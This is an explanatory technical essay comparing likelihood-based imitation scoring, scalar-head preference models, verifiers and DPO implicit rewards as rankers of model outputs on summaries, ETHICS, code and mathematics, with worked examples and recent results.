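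The researchers point out that imitation learning is particularly well placed on Lambada, because the language model learned to predict the next word in pretraining. The task also defines the correct answer as the word the passage's author wrote, so a sensible synonym counts as wrong. The frequency of a wording interferes with the ranking of summaries, but on Lambada it is very close to what the test measures.

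The imitation model isn't short of wrong answers to learn from either. If the missing word is a single token w, and z is the raw score that the output layer gives each token, the imitation loss is

−ln P(w) = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_v − z_w))

with the sum running over every other token v in the vocabulary. It has the form of the pairwise loss, but compares the right word with tens of thousands of alternatives at once. The preference model trains against one or two.

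Absolute accuracy on Lambada was fairly low. Askell and colleagues blame this largely on the official formatting, which has lower-case text, typos and stray spaces (as in "did n't"). Both methods used that format, so it doesn't explain why they tied.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a discriminator to tell human-written tokens from machine-written ones, and used it to rank Lambada answers. It did much worse than a language model's plain log-probabilities. If half the training tokens are human, an ideal discriminator gives each token the score

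D = P / (P + P_model)

where P is how often people use the token in that place and P_model is how often the model does. Suppose people write word A 60% of the time and word B 2% of the time, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The discriminator scores A at 0.55 and B at 0.67, so it ranks B first even though people use A thirty times as often.

Multiplying the odds, D / (1 − D), by P_model recovers P and restores the right order. When Askell and colleagues combined the two models this way, the result could improve on the language model alone. The discriminator had trained on many bad examples, but it learned from them to recognise machine text, which is a different skill from finding the right word.

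### Why one-word verdicts lead to a tie

Preference and imitation models also performed similarly on the four binary ETHICS tasks, where the outputs are short verdicts such as "Good" or "Bad". The published curves cover only the easier of the two test sets for each task.

The all-or-nothing scoring of groups on Justice, Deontology and Virtue magnifies small differences in accuracy per item. For a group of four independent items, raising accuracy per item from 90% to 95% raises the group score from 66% to 81%. A tie on these tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that the two methods were close on single items.

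They should be close, because the imitation loss on one-token labels turns into the pairwise loss once the model gives almost no probability to other tokens. If m is the total probability of the right label A and the wrong label B, the imitation loss splits exactly into two parts:

−ln P(A | C) = −ln m + ln(1 + exp(z_B − z_A))

The second part is the pairwise loss, with the labels' raw scores in place of the preference model's scores. The first part measures only how much probability goes to tokens other than the labels. If a model gives "Good" 0.6, "Bad" 0.3, and other tokens the remaining 0.1, the loss is 0.51, with 0.11 from the first part and 0.41 from the second (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). A model soon learns that one of the two labels always follows, and once m reaches 0.999, the first part is only 0.001.

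The scores are also equivalent at test time, because the label with the higher log-probability is the one with the higher z. Length and wording therefore don't affect the comparison. The main remaining differences are that the preference model uses a new scoring head and reads each label before scoring it. If a label takes more than one token, the identity is no longer exact, but after fine-tuning the first token at which the labels differ still determines the choice.

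The imitation data for these tasks describe bad behaviour as well as good. A description of theft followed by "Bad" is a correct example, so the imitation model trains on it, but in Code Correctness it never trains on a failing function. These four ties would probably have appeared whatever the subject of the judgements, so they are weak evidence of how well likelihood ranks right and wrong answers in general.

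### The tie on code

This argument does not extend to whole functions, because they have far too many alternatives. In the idealised derivation, keeping only correct outputs would produce a perfect ranking, but a real model has to rank versions of functions that were not in its training data.

Askell and colleagues suggest that their imitation baseline was strong because the code models had been pretrained on so much Python. This is plausible, since such a model will assign low probability to many bugs. The samples may also have suited the likelihood score, since they came from pretrained models of the same size as the ranker and none stood out for being in another author's style. In that case, log-probability can reflect the model's confidence in each step, and the Codex results had already shown that picking samples by mean log-probability beats picking at random.

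The preference model may also have been weak. It scores a function at the final token, after reading it only once, and its accuracy sometimes fell when it ranked more samples. The two methods could tie whether both rank code well or both rank it badly.

### A verifier for mathematics problems

Two months earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had found a large benefit from training on right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on human-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. To build a verifier, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned model, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the labels. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and chose the one the verifier scored highest.

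With the full training set of about 7,500 problems, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. The verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The researchers extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model, to solve 80% of the problems.

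The verifier also gained more from additional data than fine-tuning did. On small training sets it brought no benefit, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the verifier memorising correct answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning. With more problems it overtook fine-tuning, and the larger verifier needed fewer problems to do so.

However, the fine-tuned model in their baseline wrote only one solution per problem, taking the most probable token at each step, while the verifier chose from 100. The gain therefore combines the verifier's ability to rank solutions with the advantage of having many attempts. The experiment doesn't show how well an imitation model would have done by ranking the same 100 solutions by likelihood. The single solution is perhaps a rough guide to what ranking by summed log-probability would pick, since both favour probable text, but ranking by mean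 log-probability could pick quite differently.

Askell and colleagues address the apparent conflict with their own result by saying that Cobbe and colleagues trained on thousands of times less data, and that their own code models had seen a lot of similar Python. The factor of thousands presumably includes pretraining data. The number of problems differs by a factor of at most about 67 (500,000 functions against 7,500), and the number of labelled samples per model differs by a factor of only about five.

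On this account, a verifier's lead should shrink as the language model is pretrained on more text from the relevant domain. In the mathematics experiment, the lead grew with the amount of fine-tuning data. Both can be true, because more pretraining text helps the imitation model while more labelled solutions help the verifier. But no experiment here varied the amount of pretraining, so the reply remains a hypothesis. Later work by Pang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. Their 70-billion-parameter model was pretrained on a very large amount of text, yet after fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same kind of problem, it still assigned wrong solutions almost as much probability as correct ones.

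The verifier's design also shows that a scalar head differs little from a predicted label. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one vocabulary token and used its raw score, shifted and scaled by two learned numbers, to predict correctness. They trained it with a squared-error loss, and using a cross-entropy loss instead made a negligible difference. Training a language model to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each solution could produce much the same ranker. That would be imitation learning in form, but the training data would include wrong solutions.

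### Newer evidence on code

Likelihood is still a common way to choose between programs. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists it as one of four standard approaches, alongside semantic matching, running tests and asking a language model to judge.

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest recent figures for likelihood. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored one correct and three incorrect programs for each task. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the program with the highest mean log-probability was correct 21% to 37% of the time, compared with about 31% for a random pick. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, it was correct only 5% to 6% of the time, compared with about 28% for a random pick.

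In one HumanEval task, a function has to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a loop that checks the wrong positions than to a correct one-line solution.

A weak ability to recognise correct programs would not explain a score of 5%, which is far below chance. The correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, while language models wrote all the incorrect ones. Language models tend to assign higher probability to model-written text, so the test partly measured who wrote the program. On BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and colleagues also kept only tasks that three strong models had all failed, which probably made the wrong programs more convincing. Askell and colleagues avoided the authorship problem by using model-written code for both the correct and incorrect programs.

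Ribeiro and colleagues compared likelihood with a score taken from the hidden states. They subtracted the hidden state for an incorrect program from that for a correct one, found the main direction of these differences across many tasks, and scored new programs along it. This score picked the correct program 50% to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench. But the pairs they used to find the direction had the same difference in authorship. When they used pairs in which one model had written both programs, accuracy fell to between 12% and 33%. They fitted each of these directions on only five tasks, so lack of data may explain part of the drop.

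They also ranked programs that all came from models. On HumanEval, the trained ranker RankEF improved the share of problems solved by 17.7% on average, and their own method improved it by 21.3%. On BigCodeBench, however, a random pick did better than any of the existing methods they tried, so a trained ranker evidently does not always beat a simple alternative.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) turned code correctness into a task with a one-token label. They showed a model a problem and a program it had written, asked whether the program was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They compared this with a probe, a small linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether a program passes its tests. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen correct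 program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Model | Test programs | Probability of "Yes" | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Same programming language as in training | 0.759 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Different language | 0.755 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Same language | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Different language | 0.691 | 0.693 |

The probe has a clear lead in the language it was trained on but loses most or all of it in a new language. These figures mix programs for different problems, though, so a ranker can score well by recognising easy problems, which does not help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language, and for Qwen3-Coder the probability of "Yes" was the best at 0.629. Trained methods did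 better only for gpt-oss in the training language, where they scored 0.69 to 0.78.

Code Correctness also compares outputs within a problem, since each ranking covers versions of one function. Campos and colleagues show how hard it is for any method to separate such versions without running them, which makes a near-tie more believable there. However, they used the probability of "Yes" rather than the likelihood of the program, and they fitted the probes on only about a thousand programs.

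Larger trained rankers can look much stronger. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that, for "a randomly sampled pair", its reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. If those pairs combine solutions to different problems, part of the accuracy may again come from recognising easy problems. Among solutions to the same problem, the top-ranked one was correct 79.8% of the time, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random pick would have been correct.

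*The Cream Rises to the Top* (2025) reports that a trained ranker for Verilog, a language for designing chips, did better than several alternatives, including ranking programs by likelihood. Choosing from five candidates, the trained ranker solved 50.4% of one benchmark, where a perfect ranker would have solved 58.3%. The likelihood method could not be applied to closed models because their developers do not release the token probabilities it needs.

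These comparisons also depend on how researchers compute likelihood. Ribeiro and colleagues used the mean, as Askell and colleagues did, but *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses the sum, on the grounds that dividing by length can introduce biases of its own.

The pairwise loss probably wasn't what limited the preference model's performance on code. Askell and colleagues had conceded that predicting right or wrong directly would be more natural for binary tasks. But when *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) compared the two losses for training verifiers of Python code, the pairwise loss consistently led to better choices on both benchmarks. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) still uses the 2021 design, training a verifier with a scalar head and the pairwise loss on pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

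### Newer evidence on mathematics

*LEDOM* (2025) provides less direct evidence from mathematics, because it scores solutions with a language model that predicts text from right to left, not with an imitation model's likelihood. The score measures how probable the problem is given the solution. Using it to choose among 64 solutions from a mathematics model raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 73.9% for a random choice to 80.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 23.3%. These gains suggest that probabilities carry some information about correctness.

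*GenSelect* (2025) tested a trained reward model with 72 billion parameters on 256 competition problems. The model did worse than majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the reward model's training data and the solutions it had to judge.

Majority voting is closely related to ranking by likelihood. The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates the total probability the model gives that answer across all derivations and phrasings. Different wordings no longer compete, because only the short final answers are ranked. In this case, a score close to likelihood beat a trained scalar model, but on a right-or-wrong task and with the long text left out of the comparison. None of these experiments ranked the same mathematics solutions by both an imitation model's likelihood and a trained verifier,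 a comparison that has been missing since 2021.

### Kind of task or length of output

The nine tasks differ in the length of their outputs as well as in how people grade them:

| | Outputs of a sentence or more | Outputs of one word or label |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Summaries, HellaSwag, Utilitarianism: preference model ahead | No task |
| Binary | Code Correctness: about equal | Lambada and four ETHICS tasks: about equal |

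Output length could explain much of the split, so Code Correctness is the only binary task that can show whether right-or-wrong grading itself matters. If long outputs alone gave the preference model its lead, it should have led on code too.

HellaSwag weakens even that argument, because it could reasonably count as a binary task. The preference model would then be clearly ahead on one binary task with long outputs, HellaSwag, and level on the other, code. HellaSwag is the exception if the tasks are grouped by grading, and code is the exception if they are grouped by output length. The HellaSwag preference model may have learned to spot machine-written endings, and the code result may reflect the models' unusually relevant pretraining.

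We can't decide the question by counting tasks, because four of the five short binary tasks come from the same benchmark and share a format that makes a tie likely. Together they are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

The most informative experiment would fill the empty cell in the table. Researchers could train an imitation model to write a grade from 1 to 10 after each summary, rank summaries by the model's expected grade, and compare it with a preference model trained on the same judgements. They could also train one imitation model on passing functions alone and another to write "pass" or "fail" after functions of both kinds. If the second ranked code better, the reason could be either the short label or the failing functions in its training data. A third model, trained to write passing functions after a "pass" label and failing ones after a "fail" label, would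 help separate these explanations, because it would be trained on the same failures but would still rank by the probability of long text.

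## Probability scores against a scalar head when both are trained on the same pairs

Training two copies of a language model on the same preference pairs with the same pairwise loss isolates the effect of the scoring method. One copy scores outputs with a scalar head, and the other, called an implicit reward model, scores them with its token probabilities. The implicit reward model trains on rejected outputs as well as chosen ones, so it is not an imitation model.

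### The implicit reward

The score comes from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues. They start from RLHF, in which training looks for a language model π that earns a high reward r(x, y) but stays close to a reference model π_ref. A penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two models keeps them close. This problem has an exact solution, which Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, write as

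π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal model is therefore the reference model with high-reward outputs made more probable. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Both outputs in a pair follow the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels in the pairwise loss. What remains is the implicit reward:

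r_implicit(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Apart from the factor β, DPO's implicit reward is the likelihood score with a reference subtracted. DPO puts the whole expression into the pairwise loss instead of subtracting the reference after training.

β determines how far the probabilities have to move in training, but doesn't affect how a finished model ranks outputs. In the worked example on scoring formulas, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of output B by 4.0 nats and lowered that of A by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.40 and −0.05, which give a 61% probability that a labeller prefers B. With β = 0.01, the same change gives only 51%.

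### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Noam Razin and colleagues ran the matched comparison for *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated every run with three random seeds. One setting used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses, and the other used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, each with a right and a wrong solution to a math problem. Both kinds of model learned to order more than 99% of their training pairs correctly.

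The researchers then tested the models on new pairs from the same dataset, on pairs with similar content but different wording, and on pairs from another domain. To change the wording in UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, the reworded test is a set of mathematics pairs from *RewardBench*. The table gives accuracy averaged over all six models.

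| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After chat training, the scalar model leads by more than ten points on new pairs from the same dataset. Only the read-out differs, so this is direct evidence that scoring by token probabilities can make a ranker less accurate, even one trained on rejected outputs. The scalar models also spread their scores further apart relative to the overall variation in scores. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this kind of spread helps reinforcement learning.

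Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. The chat results support this less clearly than the averages suggest. Paraphrasing the responses in English lowered the scalar models' accuracy from 75.2% to 68.7% and the implicit models' from 64.6% to 57.9%, so both lost between six and seven points. Most of the gap between them existed before the paraphrasing. The researchers reply that new responses from the same dataset are also worded differently from the training responses. This is plausible, but it needs support from experiments that control the wording more tightly.

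The gap is much larger in mathematics, where the scalar models score 98.8% and the implicit models are close to guessing. Models this small probably can't check solutions that reliably. The scalar models probably learned some simpler feature that separates right from wrong solutions in both datasets, while the implicit models probably learned one that works only in RewardMATH. The comparison still shows that the read-out can determine which features carry over from one dataset to the other.

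Models trained on chat give the opposite result on the same *RewardBench* mathematics pairs, with the implicit models scoring 73.7% and the scalar models 51.3%. This one test accounts for most of the implicit models' lead in new domains. They also led on code, by 83.0% to 75.4%, but both kinds of model scored about 59% on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the implicit models' advantage to future work.

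### A smaller gap with other training data

In an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. In each experiment, they trained on one of three chat preference datasets and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the scalar model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, about what one would expect if the two methods were equally good. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. They report that the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by at most 7% under such distribution shifts.

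Two other tests changed the prompts and the responses separately. In the first, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The second kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new answers from two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and GPT-4 compared those answers. The scalar model did better in both tests.

In both comparisons, the scalar head ranks unfamiliar chat responses better, but the results differ for familiar ones. One possible reason is how long the researchers trained the models and how far they drove down the loss. Razin and colleagues made five passes over only 2,000 chat pairs and reached an average training loss below 0.04. A loss that low requires an average gap of at least 3.2 between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. They set β to 0.01, so the log-probabilities had to move apart by at least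 320 nats on average, for responses of at most about 500 tokens. An implicit model can hardly do this without changing the probabilities of many individual words, including words that have nothing to do with quality.

Lin and colleagues trained for only one or two epochs (passes through the data) and chose separate settings for each kind of model. This makes their comparison less strictly matched, although each method may have come closer to its best performance. Razin and colleagues repeated their comparison with other learning rates and values of β and got similar results, so the choice of β alone doesn't explain the gap. Nobody appears to have varied only the number of training pairs, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

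Yong Lin co-wrote both papers, so they are not entirely independent. Razin and colleagues also cite *RewardBench* as finding that implicit reward models generalise worse.

Better ranking also produced a better language model when the ranker labelled new training data. Lin and colleagues had Gemma-2B write new responses, used one of the two reward models to pick winners and losers, and trained on the results with DPO. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on a standard automatic test was 13.9% with the scalar ranker and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% for the starting model. In a similar experiment over three rounds, Zhang and colleagues measured average win rates of 72.7% with a scalar ranker and 66.8% with an implicit one, but they used different opponents, so their figures are not comparable with Lin's.

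### Replacing "yes" with "certainly"

The clearest evidence about wording comes from an artificial test by Razin and colleagues, who used 120 prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen response always expressed agreement and the rejected one disagreement. They wrote only four versions of each, such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no". They then tested the trained models on rewordings with the same meaning, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

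Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly, including those to new prompts. On the reworded responses, the scalar models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had led the implicit models to rank disagreement higher in the new wording.

The choice of sentences may have contributed to this reversal. Two of the four original rejected responses begin with "My judgement", and none of the chosen ones begins with "My", so an implicit model would learn to make "My" less probable as a first word. Both reworded responses that express agreement begin with "My response would be", so they would score lower because of their first word. This is still a failure to generalise beyond wording, but the accuracy might have been nearer 50% with other sentences. The test also used only two reworded versions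 of agreement and two of disagreement, so the 2% accuracy comes from very few distinct comparisons.

### How one training step changes the two scores

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how a single training step on one pair changes the score of a response outside that pair. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed and training changes only the output layer. For a scalar head, the change in the score of a new response y is

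Δr(y) = η g × ⟨h(y), h(y_good) − h(y_bad)⟩

η is the learning rate, and g is how strongly the pairwise loss pushes to widen the gap. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two hidden states point in similar directions. The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its words affect this change only through the hidden state, which reflects meaning, so a paraphrase's score tends to move with the original's.

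For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response and a token in one of the training responses. Each term again contains an inner product of hidden states, but multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. If the token u in the new response and the token v in the training response occur in contexts where the model's predictions are π₁ and π₂, the coefficient is

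ρ = 1[u = v] − π₂(u) − π₁(v) + Σ π₁(t) π₂(t)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they match, ρ is positive, and similarity to a chosen response raises the score as it should. When they differ, ρ can be negative, particularly if each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. That is often the case for synonyms. Similarity to a chosen response then lowers the score.

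Suppose a question has four possible one-word answers, and the training pair is "yes" (chosen) and "no" (rejected). To keep the scalar head simple, let each answer's hidden state be a single number that measures agreement. The last two columns show the effect of one step, in arbitrary units that can't be compared between columns.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Hidden state after the answer | Change in scalar score | Change in implicit reward |
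|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The scalar head scores "certainly" almost the same as "yes" and "nope" almost the same as "no". The implicit model raises the raw score of "yes" by 1, lowers that of "no" by 1, and leaves the other two unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to one, all four log-probabilities then fall by 0.2. "Certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from this step about which of them is better.

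The researchers prove that this continues however long training lasts. Their theorem assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, every training response is one token long, both kinds of model can order the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. Both models then reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, whatever the hidden states are. The scalar model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the direction that best separates chosen from rejected hidden states in the training data also separates the new pair.

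These assumptions are strong, since real responses contain many tokens, most of which will have appeared somewhere in training, and training normally changes the hidden states too. But the implicit models still failed in the agreement test, where the researchers trained all the parameters and the responses had several tokens. In hidden states measured before training, the separating direction from the original responses ordered every reworded pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others. The models therefore already had the information needed to rank the paraphrases, but only the scalar head used it well.

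The implicit reward was still less accurate when Razin and colleagues removed either of two other differences between it and the scalar head. The implicit reward uses the hidden states at every token, including some that come before the meaning of the response is clear, so they trained scalar models that also use all of them. It also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained implicit models without a reference.

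### Judging an answer without being able to write one

A rival explanation is that a probability score is harder to learn than a scalar head's score. The model can only give correct answers a high score by making them more probable, so it seems that it must learn to write them in order to recognise them. A scalar head only has to check answers, which for many problems is much easier than writing them. In 2025 Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues used this difference to explain why language models trained with DPO usually turn out worse than those trained with RLHF.

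For ranking, the argument fails because the implicit reward depends on how much an output's probability changes from the reference model, not on how probable the output is. Razin and colleagues construct a model that multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct answer then has a higher implicit reward than every wrong one. If the gap in reward is δ, the total probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 7.4 for δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new model could rank every correct solution above every wrong one and still solve the problem only about seven times in a million.

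The limit becomes useless if the gap is large compared with β, since exp(δ/β) soon exceeds any real improvement. The construction also proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. The researchers therefore tested the idea on graphs of ten points, some joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up each step, but no fast general method is known for finding one.

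The researchers trained implicit and scalar models with a billion parameters on 1,000 graphs, each with one correct route and one incorrect ordering of the points. On 200 new graphs, the implicit models picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the scalar models 98.0%. The implicit models learned to do this without learning to write correct routes themselves. When asked to write a route for each training and test graph, they got none right.

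This task also suits a probability score because every answer consists of the same ten labels, written the same way, so new wording can't cause problems. The result is strong evidence against the rival explanation of the accuracy gap, but it answers only part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. They were mainly concerned with the quality of the trained models' own outputs, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing answers may still matter for that quality.

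### Probabilities of a verdict

Token probabilities can rank responses well if the model assigns them to a verdict on the response instead of to the response itself. Razin and colleagues also trained models that read a prompt and a response, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Training used the ordinary next-token loss to make "Yes" more probable after chosen responses and "No" more probable after rejected ones. These models have no scalar head, and their loss does not compare two responses directly.

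Although the models that answer "Yes" or "No" use a language model's normal output layer, they behaved like scalar models. They ranked the reworded expressions of agreement perfectly and coped better with new wording in the larger tests than implicit reward models did. Calculating a single training step shows why. Training directly changes the probabilities of only "Yes" and "No", which are the same tokens for every response, so the response affects the score mainly through the hidden state. The implicit models' weakness therefore comes from scoring a response by the probability of its own words, not from using the normal output layer.

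A model trained to give a verdict does not always predict preferences as well as one with a scalar head. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter judge to read two responses and answer "A" or "B". It agreed with a larger language model's preferences 68.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a scalar preference model and 52.2% for the same judge without training. The judge started from a different language model than the one they normally used for the scalar head, so the type of output may not explain the whole difference.

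### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the gap arises because the implicit model is too flexible. They took Anthropic's preference-labelled dialogues and reassigned the label on every training pair by coin flip, but kept the original labels on the validation pairs. A model can fit random labels only by memorising individual pairs.

Both kinds of model started from the same fine-tuned version of Pythia-1.4B and trained for three epochs at the same learning rate, with several values of β. The scalar models' training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the level of random guessing. The implicit models' training loss fell almost to zero, but their validation loss rose because their predictions had become confident about meaningless labels. The results appear only as curves, but the two groups are far apart at every value of β.

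The researchers attribute this to the size of the read-out. The scalar head has about 2,000 weights and produces one number per response. The language model's output layer has about 103 million, and the implicit reward sums a separate term for every token, so training can distinguish a response by adjusting the probability of a few unusual words. They also prove an upper bound on the error of a fitted preference model, which grows with the number of functions the model can represent. They present the bound as a guide to how error scales, not as a precise prediction for large networks.

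The implicit models memorised faster under these conditions, but the experiment does not show that a scalar model cannot memorise. The scalar models also trained all the layers below the head, more than a billion parameters, and might have fitted the random labels too with more epochs or a higher learning rate. Using the same β does not make the two losses equivalent, because β multiplies a sum over many tokens for the implicit models and a single number for the scalar models. The scalar runs with β = 1 partly address this. The learning rate was also ten times the one the researchers used for DPO in their main experiments, which probably made memorising easier for the implicit models.

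Memorisation and dependence on wording are compatible explanations. A model that can fit a pair by changing the probability of a few particular words will memorise the pair easily but generalise poorly to a paraphrase. This might also help explain why the gap on familiar chat data appeared when models trained on 2,000 pairs five times, but not in Lin and colleagues' shorter training runs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on meaningful labels. The scalar model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses. But the labels came from another scalar reward model, which may have favoured the scalar head. They also say that all the experiments shared a learning rate, but list a rate for the scalar model that is ten times the DPO rate. The random-label test, which used equal learning rates, is better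 evidence about the read-out.

### What applies to an imitation model

An imitation model also scores a response by the probability of the response's exact words, so it has the same difficulty with paraphrases. Its loss may make this worse. Suppose the model in the four-answer example takes a next-token training step on "yes" alone, still with fixed hidden states. In the units of the implicit reward column, the log-probabilities change by +0.5 for "yes", −0.4 for "certainly", −0.3 for "no" and −0.2 for "nope". The loss pushes down each alternative in proportion to how probable it already is, so "certainly", the best synonym, falls the most, whereas DPO lowered "certainly" and "nope" equally.

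With fixed hidden states, as in the four-answer example, alternatives to the training answer tend to lose probability. Real fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, which can outweigh this effect. Hong, Lee and Thorne found that training on chosen dialogue responses raised the probability of the rejected ones too.

The closest match to an imitation model's read-out is the implicit model without a reference, which ranked less accurately than a scalar head even though it had trained on comparisons. Some of the preference model's lead on ranked tasks could therefore come from the read-out, but how much is uncertain. Askell and colleagues tested summaries from the same dataset they trained on, and on familiar data the gap in the matched comparisons ranges from zero to more than ten points. If the larger gap came from repeating a small dataset, the smaller figure may be the better guide, because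 Askell and colleagues had 64,000 pairs of summaries for training. The matched comparisons also summed log-probabilities, while Askell and colleagues averaged theirs.

Base frequency is a problem for imitation learning but not for DPO, whose pairwise loss gives common outputs no advantage. A DPO model's accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of an imitation model's, and probably too high on ranked tasks.

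The argument that a model can judge answers without being able to write them also applies only partly. It depends on subtracting the reference, which lets a correct answer score highly even when it is very improbable. With a plain likelihood score, a perfect ranker must give some correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. The model's most probable output would therefore be correct, although random sampling could still miss it if there were enough wrong answers.

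The theorem about unseen tokens does not apply to short verdicts, such as those in ETHICS, because the same labels appear in training and testing. Code falls in between, since programs reuse a small set of keywords but can express the same computation in many ways. None of the matched comparisons involved training on code, so the tie on that task remains hard to explain by the read-out alone.

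## Selecting samples and training further with likelihood scores

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a ranker orders pairs that researchers have already assembled, but developers mostly use rankers to pick the best of many samples or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Both uses favour outputs with unusually high scores, and a score can be unusually high because the output is good or because the score is wrong.

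### Errors at the top of a ranking

Suppose half of a model's samples are correct, and a ranker's only error is to score some wrong answers, 1% of all samples, above every correct one. These overrated answers are 2% of the wrong ones, so the ranker still correctly orders 98% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The top-ranked of k samples is correct if the group contains no overrated answer and at least one right one, which has probability 0.99ᵏ − 0.49ᵏ.

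| Number of samples | 1 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the top-ranked sample is correct | 50% | 74% | 93% | 74% | 37% |

With 100 samples, a random pick would do better than this ranker.

A few large errors in the score harm selection more than many small ones. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A ranker using this score orders only 75% of random pairs correctly, but its choice from 100 samples is 1.8 standard deviations better than the average sample, compared with 2.5 for a perfect ranker. Pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how well a ranker selects, because rare errors barely change pairwise accuracy, however large they are.

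Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in the likelihood score much further than selection. Picking the best of 100 samples makes any output at most 100 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so an overrated output that initially appears once in a million samples can become the model's usual answer.

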